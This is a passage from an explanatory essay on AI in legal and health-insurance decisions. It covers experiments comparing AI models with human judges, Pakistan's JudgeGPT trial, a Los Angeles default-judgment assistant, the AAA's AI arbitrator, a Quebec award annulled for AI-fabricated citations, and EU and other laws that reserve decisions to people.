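Several states now legally require what UnitedHealth promised in its documents. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional to make any refusal based on medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such refusals personally and to use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. These laws apply to state-regulated insurers. Federal law largely exempts Medicare Advantage plans from them, and they don't cover traditional Medicare, so WISeR's patients depend on CMS's own version of the rule.

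A doctor's signature on a decision does not always show that the doctor considered the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. They used software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests. Cigna replied that these reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care.

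The time WISeR's reviewers spend on each request isn't public, but the number of refusals gives a rough idea of their workload. Two companies refused over 20,000 requests in three months, or around 320 per working day. Reviewing those would take about ten full-time clinicians at 15 minutes each, but fewer than two at two minutes each. The real workload is larger, because reviewers also see the requests they end up approving. People often stop monitoring a system that is usually right, and a company may gain when its reviewers do. If it hurries them, it saves on salaries and, if hurried reviewers tend to go along with the software, is also paid for more refusals.

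Even a hurried signature makes a licensed professional responsible for the refusal and prevents a software fault from refusing thousands of people overnight without anyone noticing. In theory, it also gives the patient's doctor someone to argue with. But according to DelBene's letter, doctors reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone for these conversations, and CMS found that some of Virtix's decision letters were blank or incomplete.

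CMS could test whether the reviewers are exercising judgement by giving them, unmarked among their usual cases, some requests that the software would have approved. It could then compare how often they refuse each kind and how long they take. If reviewers refused many of the requests that the software would have approved, they would probably be treating the fact that a request was sent to them as a reason to refuse it.

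## Deciding a legal appeal: AI that follows the law more strictly than judges

Researchers test judges much as CMS could test its reviewers. They give many judges the same case, change a detail that legally shouldn't matter, and see whether the decisions change. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, repeated two of these experiments with AI models instead of judges. The models followed the law more strictly than the judges had, and people disagree about whether that makes them better at judging.

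In both experiments the facts were settled and only the law was in question, so the reference standard is what other lawyers think the law requires.

### The war-crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the first experiment, with 31 US federal judges. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide a lightly edited version of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The researchers randomly varied whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, and whether a precedent (an earlier decision on the same legal question) supported upholding or overturning the conviction. The precedent was weak, so the judges had some room to depart from it.

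Law professors predicted that the precedent would affect judges' decisions more than the defendant's character would. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. If that figure means percentage points, the gap is about seven of the 15 or 16 judges who saw each defendant. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but 31 judges are too few to estimate its size precisely.

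In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students were influenced by the precedent and not by the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Like the students, it followed the precedent, and the sympathetic portrayal made no difference. The researchers tried to make it decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, separately, by telling it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes acknowledged the defendant's good qualities but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

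*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* summarizes Posner and Saran's study and concludes that this formalism is embedded in the model's architecture. Claude, Anthropic's model, drafted the summary, and the researchers lightly edited it. The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which is that some prompts failed to change one model's behavior. A company could perhaps train the same architecture to give sympathy more weight.

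### Rules, standards and a car accident

The second experiment compared two kinds of law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, settles the answer in advance from a few facts. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", states an aim and leaves someone to work out what it requires in each case. Driving at 38 on an empty road to get a bleeding child to hospital breaks the rule but perhaps not the standard, while driving at 28 past a school in thick fog obeys the rule but probably breaks the standard. Rules are predictable, but they give the wrong answer in some cases their writers didn't foresee. A good judge applying a standard can get those cases right, though two good judges may disagree.

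American states use either a rule or a standard to decide which state's law governs an accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case connected to Kansas and Nebraska. The judges were to imagine sitting either in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, where the standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.

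| | Crash in Kansas, both parties from Nebraska | Crash in Nebraska, both parties from Kansas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court in Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| Court in South Dakota (standard) | Probably Nebraska law | Probably Kansas law |

The choice of state law affected how much money the injured person could get, because one state's law capped damages. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

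Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. In a 2021 draft, they also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time. In a 2023 summary of the study, they added that judges somewhat favoured the plaintiff under both approaches, and that those who were supposed to apply the standard tended to use the old rule about the place of the accident instead.

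Posner and Saran published their version, *Silicon Formalism*, in January 2026. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models made errors, as the judges had.

An "error" in this study is a departure from the law, but Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives. A perfect score is therefore more impressive for Wyoming than for South Dakota. In South Dakota, it means the model always agreed with the researchers about which state had the closer connection, and a thoughtful judge might have had reason to disagree.

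There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Klerman and Spamann's paper was public before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model may have seen the case and the right answers in training. The judges also worked alone and under time pressure. In a 2025 published conversation with Rapoport, a law professor, the federal bankruptcy judge Norton describes reading the briefs, doing her own research and discussing the issues with her law clerks before she decides. A judge with clerks would probably make fewer mistakes about which state's law applies. I still expect a current model to be better than most judges at this task, because it consists largely of finding the applicable test and following it.

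AI models also aren't formalists in every role. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 leading models play jurors in controversial criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. A simulated juror's assigned ideology strongly affected the severity of its verdict. The defendant's courtroom statement mattered too, and an emotional appeal could make the verdict harsher, as sometimes happens with human juries. Jurors and appeal judges have different jobs, so this doesn't contradict Posner and Saran, but it suggests that the strictness they found depends partly on the role a model is given.

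### Error or correction

A judge who departs from the law may have made a mistake, or may have seen that following the law would produce an injustice. A Washington Post extract in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* describes the first experiment as showing either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom.

Posner and Saran lean towards seeing judges' departures from the law as wisdom. They argue, in a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, that judges can depart from rules when following them would have bad moral or social results, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o decided like a student, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals.

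That argument assumes that every way judges differ from students is an improvement. Some surely are, but people also pick up bad habits with experience, especially if they seldom find out that they were wrong. In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, experience made no consistent difference to clinicians' performance.

A larger study makes it harder to believe that judges depart from the law to correct injustice. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports an experiment in which 299 judges in seven countries decided a version of the war-crimes case and also chose a prison sentence. Besides the precedent and the defendant's character, the researchers varied a sentence "anchor", a short, medium or long term that appeared in the case papers but had no legal relevance. The precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than the effects of the defendant's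 character and the anchor. A judge who is lenient to a repentant defendant may be correcting the law, but it's hard to see what injustice is corrected when an irrelevant number influences the decision.

The car accident case fits the idea of correction better. If judges thought it unfair to cap an injured person's compensation, they would have awarded the full amount whether or not they liked the plaintiff, and many of them did roughly that. But they may simply have misread a confusing area of law.

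Neither experiment can separate the two explanations, because neither varied whether the law would produce an injustice. A better one would vary that as well as the defendant's character:

| | Precedent gives a fair result | Precedent gives an unjust result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeable defendant | Only a judge swayed by sympathy departs from it | Both kinds of judge depart from it |
| Unlikeable defendant | Neither departs from it | Only a judge who corrects injustice departs from it |

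The bottom right cell is more informative than the others because a judge who bends the law for an unpleasant man with a good case does something a strict model would fail to do. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which results were unjust, so the experiment would need a moral reference standard as well as a legal one.

### Volokh's test

If a future model made exceptions as well as the best judges do, some objections to AI judges would disappear and others wouldn't, so imagining such a model helps sort them. But somebody would first need a way to tell that the model had become that good.

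In his 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a blind competition. A program and ten average human performers would each carry out, say, ten tasks, and ten experts would grade the results without knowing which were the program's. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average performer. It wouldn't have to beat the best, because the best aren't available for every case. A program intended for the Supreme Court would be tested against experienced appeal judges, who are the usual candidates.

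For questions of law, Volokh's criterion is persuasion. A program that can write persuasive legal briefs could write an opinion for each possible result, compare them, and adopt the most persuasive one. If the experts find that opinion convincing, they have in effect concluded that its result is correct. Volokh thinks how the program reached the result shouldn't matter, just as it wouldn't matter for a program that made reliable diagnoses.

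*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticizes lawyers and scholars who consider language models already "good enough" to help judges interpret legal texts. It objects that a model can produce persuasive text without any legal reasoning behind it. The comparison with diagnosis is the weak point, because a biopsy can show that a persuasive diagnosis is wrong.

Volokh could answer that human opinions have the same problem, and the war-crimes experiment supports him. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never the defendant's character. A panel reading those opinions could not have known that sympathy had influenced the results. This weakens the claim that human opinions are more honest, but it also weakens Volokh's test, because an expert panel can tell whether an opinion is well argued but not whether the same judge would have written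 an equally good opinion for the other side if the defendant had been less sympathetic.

So the test also needs pairs of cases that differ only in something irrelevant, to check that the program decides both the same way. Models would be easier to test this way than judges, since a court could run the same appeal through a model a thousand times, changing only the defendant's life story.

Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. A program would first draft opinions for a judge to review, and if judges consistently adopted its drafts, it could be allowed to make the decisions itself. But as with the radiologists who overrode their software less and less, a high adoption rate wouldn't by itself show that the drafts were good.

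### Mercy and equal treatment

The most familiar objection to an AI judge is that it would apply the law without mercy. Most of this objection would no longer apply if the AI made exceptions as well as the best judges do. The driver with the bleeding child has an excuse that anyone can state, and a model that identifies it will excuse her. GPT-4o's strictness doesn't show that other models would be as strict.

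The war-crimes case is a poor example of mercy because the appeal was about whether to uphold a conviction. If two officers supplied the same militia with the same weapons, many people would give a shorter sentence to one who apologised and wrote to the victims' families than to one who insulted the court. But if supplying the militia was a crime, both men committed it, and overturning only one conviction would treat them unequally for a reason unrelated to the crime.

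Sympathy also favours defendants who are articulate, look respectable and can afford a lawyer who presents them well. A strict model removes that advantage, but it also makes no exceptions for people who deserve them.

Writing down the reason for an exception helps to distinguish a good exception from favouritism. If a judge writes that she is excusing a driver because a child's life was in danger, the next driver in that position can ask for the same treatment, and a prosecutor can argue that the danger wasn't real. The judges in the experiment gave no such reason, so later defendants would have had none to rely on.

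Some people value mercy because it is a gift that the offender has no right to. On that view, a program that grants it whenever certain conditions are met isn't being merciful, however good its results. The improved model doesn't answer this part of the objection. But this seems a fairly weak reason to keep a human judge, because the prisoner goes home on the same day either way, and a judge can withhold such a gift from people she dislikes.

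### Reasons the judge actually holds

A person who loses an appeal is owed an explanation, and presumably it should give the actual reason for the decision. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said the first obstacle to AI judges is that they give plausible legal arguments, but it isn't clear that those arguments produced the decision.

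The 2016 experiment shows that this is also unclear for human judges. Some may have concealed their sympathy, and others probably didn't notice it. Posner calls the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them the "paradox of the official story". Models learn the official story because they learn law largely from published opinions, and it is slightly odd to criticize them for then behaving as judges say judges should.

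Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes an argument that is meant to hold however accurate AI becomes. Even if an AI system correctly predicted how a good judge would decide a case, it would do so using correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. The judge would decide for the defendant because the law, properly understood, is on his side, while the system would reach the same result because his case resembles others in its wording.

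How far this objection applies to a particular model is partly an empirical question. If changing the wording of a case changes the result while changing its legally important facts doesn't, the objection is plainly right about that model. If the result follows the facts however they are worded, what the model lacks is less obvious. One answer is that only someone who understands the law can decide a case because of it. That answer doesn't depend on results, so no experiment like Posner and Saran's can refute it, but it also doesn't identify anything in the decision itself that the losing party could object to.

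For most practical purposes, a written reason is useful even if it wasn't the judge's actual reason for the decision. A higher court can check it, and lawyers can use it to predict how the next case will be decided. A model can supply such reasons, and the University of Chicago Law School reports Posner's view that a model's opinions can be hard to tell from a judge's.

### Developing the law

Appeal courts also make law, because lower courts follow their decisions in later cases. A model that always followed precedent would leave bad precedents in place until a legislature or a higher court removed them.

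Human judges who follow the law strictly can still help to change it. Norton told Rapoport that when the law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it". But she might add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, and urge the appeal court above her to reconsider. A model could be set up to write such footnotes, but people might not read them, since a judge's complaint carries weight partly because she rarely makes one.

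It is unclear what it would mean for a model to make exceptions as well as the best judges, and so whether this objection would still apply to such a model. The best judges largely agree that the driver with the bleeding child deserves leniency, but they disagree about when a court should overturn its own precedents and how to read a constitution. On those questions, a model would have to side with some of them against others.

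Volokh considers choosing AI judges by their judicial philosophy, as presidents try to do with human judges. This would at least make the choice of philosophy visible. But presidents appoint human judges one at a time, and those judges disagree with one another and with their predecessors. When two American appeal courts interpret a law differently, lawyers can compare the results, and the Supreme Court can pick the better interpretation. If every court used the same model, its first answer to an open question would apply everywhere, and nobody would see how the alternative worked. Using several models would help only if their answers differed.

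### Being judged in turn

The remaining objection is that a judge should be someone others can hold to account. *What is it like to be a Judge*, a preprint, argues that a human judge remains the same accountable person over time, while a company may retrain or replace a model before anyone hears the appeal against its decision. On this argument, a model may not last long enough to have an obligation to the parties.

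Replacing models is partly a practical problem, since a court could keep a copy of the version that decided the case. Human judges also retire or die before appeals are heard, and the higher court reviews the decision rather than the judge. The argument is stronger when it concerns what happens to the judge afterwards. A judge who decides badly can be criticised by name, passed over for promotion or, in an extreme case, removed. She also lives under the law she applies. As far as anyone knows, none of this can happen to a model in a way that matters to it.

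In practice this accountability is limited. American federal judges serve for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay and very rarely removes one. The judges who were influenced by a war criminal's good manners would never have had to answer for it, because nobody could have known. A legislature might make the people who choose and maintain an AI judge answerable for it, as the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for missed disease. They could be asked why they chose that model, but probably couldn't explain why it decided a particular appeal as it did.

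Still, this objection would apply even to a model that made perfect exceptions, because it doesn't depend on the model being worse at anything. It is strongest in cases that the law leaves open. Posner said of a close call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A person's decision in such a case is no more accurate than a model's, but the losing side can at least object to a decision that a particular person made and will have to defend when a similar case comes up.

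## AI in working courts and arbitration: which parts of the task are handed over

Courts and arbitrators have so far given AI smaller jobs than deciding a whole appeal. They use it to look up the law, improve a judge's prose, or draft a decision that a person then signs. Researchers are also testing whether it can check that a creditor has filed the right papers. Some of these jobs involve much more judgement than others, but the signature on a decision doesn't show which of them AI did.

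### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were waiting in its courts in 2024. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a large test of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for Pakistan's trial judges that the researchers built with the judiciary. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now well behind the best. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, gives the ten most relevant extracts to the model, and cites them in footnotes so that the judge can check the answer.

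The trial enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, from 118 district courts and randomly assigned them to three groups. The targeted training was six evening classes on using JudgeGPT, with warnings about invented citations.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
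| JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Pakistan's records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts where many judges had received the tool and targeted training in early 2024 with districts where few or none had. In the median district, about 20% of judges had received both, and the estimates imply that the court resolved 1,848 more cases a year as a result, or 6.3% of the average.

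That is a surprisingly large effect. If the treated fifth of judges produced the whole gain, each of them resolved roughly 30% more cases, although trained judges logged in only about three times a fortnight. The researchers checked whether the judges' colleagues also benefited and found no sign that they did. The study randomised judges, not districts, and the court records include only one year after the first training. The tool probably helped courts resolve more cases, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, or on the estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved about $38.

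In nearly 60% of their prompts, the judges asked JudgeGPT to explain law, procedure or a legal concept. In another fifth, they had already decided what the text should say and wanted help writing it. In the remaining fifth, they asked for something closer to judging, such as which decision was right, or a full opinion written with little input from them. That would be around 40 prompts for a judge with targeted training.

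Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges don't seem to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. This fairly describes most prompts, but the remaining fifth are harder to interpret, because a judge who asks for the right decision may be testing a view she already holds or may be about to copy the answer. Training moved judges towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where a chatbot is more likely to produce fabricated information.

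### What appeals and good prose can show

The appeal rate fell slightly where more judges had the tool, whereas one would expect it to rise if judges were resolving more cases by rushing and deciding them badly. For a typical difference in exposure, the fall was less than 1% of the average rate, and it did not pass the strictest statistical checks, so the safest reading is that appeals did not rise.

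That is only partly reassuring, because people appeal when they can afford to and expect to win, not whenever the court was wrong. If a farmer wrongly loses a field and can't pay a lawyer to appeal, the records will show a resolved case with no appeal, just as they would if the judge had been right. A more fluent judgment might also persuade people with good grounds for appeal to give up. The figures also count appeals filed within the trial courts, not their outcomes, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these decisions.

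The researchers also used a GPT model to compare the quality of pairs of opinions by the same judge, one from before the training and one from after. Judges supplied about 4,000 of their opinions through the courses. The model preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and 42% for the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers, who didn't know which opinion was which, together agreed with the model 70.6% of the time. They agreed with each other 73.0% of the time, so the model was measuring something lawyers recognise as quality.

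But someone who reads only the opinion sees only the facts the judge chose to include. If the judge believed a lying witness, good writing makes the mistake harder to notice. An opinion can also leave out what influenced the judge, as the simulated war-crimes appeal showed. A better test would be to have experienced judges decide a random sample of cases again, using the full files and without seeing the first result. This would still measure agreement between judges, but it could reveal cases where the first judge ignored half the evidence.

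### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

When someone sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, the court can enter a default judgment, which gives the creditor what it asks for without a trial. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so usually nobody is there to object if the debt is too old or the company suing doesn't own it.

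The law requires the court to check requests for default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's staff attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking over a dozen requirements. The files in the study averaged 55 pages, too long to read properly in that time. In an audit of 188 default judgments won by companies that buy up debts, 4% had defects serious enough that the company should not have won at all, 10% should have been for a smaller amount, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. The court handles up to 30,000 requests a year, so if the 4% is typical, over a thousand people a year may be losing cases that the court should have rejected.

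The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to design a "Default Assistant" that checks seven requirements. These include that the company sued within four years of the last payment and that it has evidence of every sale of the debt since the original lender wrote it off. The assistant finds relevant quotations and tables in the file, highlights them in the original documents, and writes a recommendation based on them. A staff member then checks the recommendation, and the staff and the judge still make the decision.

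In a test with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching long documents, where errors fell by up to 62%. However, the students had more time than court staff do. Worledge and colleagues present the assistant as a proof of concept, and it has not yet been shown to work in a busy court.

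This seems like a good task for AI because most of the requirements involve little value judgement, and three law students who checked the same file usually agreed. A reviewer can also check a highlighted sentence in a few seconds. The danger is that the assistant will miss a relevant page. If it marks a requirement as satisfied and quotes a plausible payment date, a reviewer with four minutes probably won't look for a different date 30 pages later.

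A person still has to decide how strong a company's evidence should be before a court lets the company take part of someone's wages, because the assistant can't. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, or second-hand evidence, which would make checking by hand slower, though the assistant might make it practical. Once software contains one reading of the law, changing that reading also means changing the software, and the researchers say they haven't solved this problem.

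### A construction dispute before the AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the two sides agree to accept the decision of someone they choose. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* that an AI system would draft some of these decisions. The system handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents, without live witnesses. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* reports that the association trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases.

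Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for extra work on a warehouse roof, and the owner replies that the original price included that work. The table follows their case through the process that the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opting in | Nothing | Both sides agree to use it |
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources | Each side checks and corrects the summaries |
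| Overview | Writes a timeline and summaries of the case and its main issues | Both sides comment, and the arbitrator sees their comments |
| Analysis | Summarises the key issues, then analyses them | The arbitrator edits the summaries and gives the AI feedback on its analyses |
| Award | Drafts the decision | The arbitrator revises it and issues it |

The builder and the owner never see the AI's analyses or its draft. They might both approve an accurate summary, and the AI might then interpret "all weatherproofing" in the contract to include the extra work. That interpretation decides the case, but neither of them can comment on it. Only the arbitrator can catch a bad interpretation, and the arbitrator sees it as part of a finished argument for one result.

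The association says on its website that a human always decides, but under its opt-in rules both sides consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision" that a person reviews, validates and finalises (American Arbitration Association). The two statements are compatible if arbitrators actually reconsider the draft. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. As with the radiologists' overrides, though, a low number of changes could mean either that the drafts were good or that the checking was poor.

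The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator hadn't issued any awards by March 2026, four months after its launch, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). For comparison, the association's *2025 AAA Annual Report* counts almost 12,000 new business disputes in a year. The association says the system resolves cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% more cheaply, but Faegre Drinker says those figures come from early testing.

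The association planned to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later in 2026, and to offer a simulator from June that uses the same AI reasoning (Dechert). One side submits its arguments and gets a non-binding forecast of the result. If the builder and the owner both trusted such forecasts and settled based on them, the AI would in effect have decided their dispute without an arbitrator looking at it. However, either of them could still refuse to settle, and people already settle based on their lawyers' guesses.

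### What consent and low stakes change

A builder and a property owner might sensibly agree to a less accurate process if it is cheaper. Suppose an ordinary arbitrator gets 10% of cases wrong, and an AI process gets 15% wrong but saves each side $4,000. A wrong decision transfers $40,000 from one side to the other. When they sign the building contract, neither knows who would be in the right in a dispute, so each can expect its gains and losses from errors to roughly cancel out, and each still saves $4,000.

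Once a dispute has started, a builder who is sure of his case will count the extra five points of risk as a loss. They cost him $2,000 on average, so he should still accept. On a claim of $400,000 they would cost him $20,000, and he should refuse unless the saving grew as well. The side with the weaker case would gladly accept the less accurate process. This may be one reason why few people agree to the AI arbitrator after a dispute has started.

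None of this applies to bail. When a court wrongly jails a defendant, nobody else gains the weeks he loses, and he never agreed to the procedure.

A private arbitration award also binds only the two sides, so a strange reading of "weatherproofing" needn't affect anyone else. That makes such a reading less worrying than a model's first answer to an open legal question becoming law in every court. A system trained on past awards may still tend to repeat them, including the bad ones.

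Consent means less when one side writes the contract and the other can only accept it. The association also handles consumer and employment disputes. A customer who clicks "I agree" to get a phone connected hasn't chosen an AI arbitrator in the way two construction companies can. The phone company expects thousands of disputes, so it has much more reason than the customer to find out which side the system's errors tend to favor.

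### Whether people accept an AI judge as fair

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested how fair people think an AI judge would be. In two experiments, people rated legal proceedings led by a human judge as fairer than those led by an AI judge.

The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when people could understand its decision. In some comparisons, people rated an AI court as no less fair than a human one. A hearing also makes a human court seem fairer, so the gap closes most easily when the AI court offers a hearing and the human court does not. Many real court procedures offer no hearing, including default judgments in Los Angeles.

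The gap arose mainly because people doubted that the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly. They were less worried about whether it would let them speak or understand their point of view. Part of the gap may therefore disappear as people see AI get more things right. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin and colleagues found that trust in algorithmic judges was especially low in emotionally complex cases, so people may be less willing to accept an AI's decision in a divorce than in a dispute over a roof.

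These people were reacting to imagined cases and had nothing to lose. A more basic limit is that people can feel heard even when no one has listened. An AI judge, like a human one, could let a tenant talk for an hour, explain the decision clearly, and still reach exactly the result it would have reached without hearing from her. To find out whether its hearings mattered, a court would have to check how often something said in them changed the decision.

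### An award that a Quebec court annulled

A care provider in Montreal claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority. In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court judge annulled the award because it relied on cases and legal commentary that didn't exist. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

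The judge objected that the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to an AI tool, and greater accuracy would not by itself have answered that objection. The judge did not find that the arbitrator had reached the wrong result, and Quebec's courts can't annul an award just because its legal reasoning is wrong. A new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again, because the care provider sent its formal notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay.

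The judgment gives several reasons. The two sides had chosen this arbitrator and could expect the decision to be his. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations confidential, which is difficult if he types them into a chatbot. And people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it.

The last reason seems the strongest. An arbitrator who edits a fluent draft misses the useful experience of getting stuck halfway through a paragraph because the argument doesn't work. The same worry applies to the American AI arbitrator, although there the argument from choice supports using the AI draft, because the parties agreed to it.

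The judgment is less convincing on the limits of AI. It describes programs that follow fixed logic to a predetermined result and generally can't take human values into account. That description fits older software better than current language models, which can at least discuss a litigant's circumstances and adjust their answers.

The ruling leaves room for AI, since arbitrators may still use research assistants and similar help if they remain responsible for the drafting. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* argues that using AI to draft the award would not in itself have justified annulling it if the arbitrator had checked that the sources were real. On that view, an arbitrator could let AI do all the reasoning, check only the citations, and sign the award. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell. An American court might have had to answer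 that question in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, where the losing side said that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

### Laws that reserve decisions to people

The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which the Quebec Superior Court quotes, explicitly forbid judges to delegate a decision to an assistant or a computer program, however capable it is. The guidelines mainly keep the judge responsible for the decision, but a judge can be fully responsible for a decision she hardly thought about.

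European law tries to take account of how a decision was made, even when a person has signed it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

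Under European regulators' guidance, a company can't avoid Article 22 by employing someone to click "approve", because a decision still counts as "solely" automated unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. To use this ruling, the applicant has to find out how heavily the lender relied on the score, which is rarely easy.

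The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. It classes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as "high-risk", and treats similar uses in arbitration the same way. Routine administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is excluded. According to the preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the person in charge can understand, disregard or override the output. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

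The Act also requires developers to help users avoid relying on the output automatically, but it can't ensure that a judge with 40 files to review reads the later ones as carefully as the first.

In India, the Kerala High Court's 2025 policy for district courts bans the use of AI to reach any finding or order. It also requires courts to record each use of AI and how a person checked the result. The ban is as hard to enforce as Canada's, but if the record included the AI's draft, a higher court could compare that draft with the final judgment to see what the judge changed. The comparison wouldn't show whether the judge had thought about the paragraphs she left alone.
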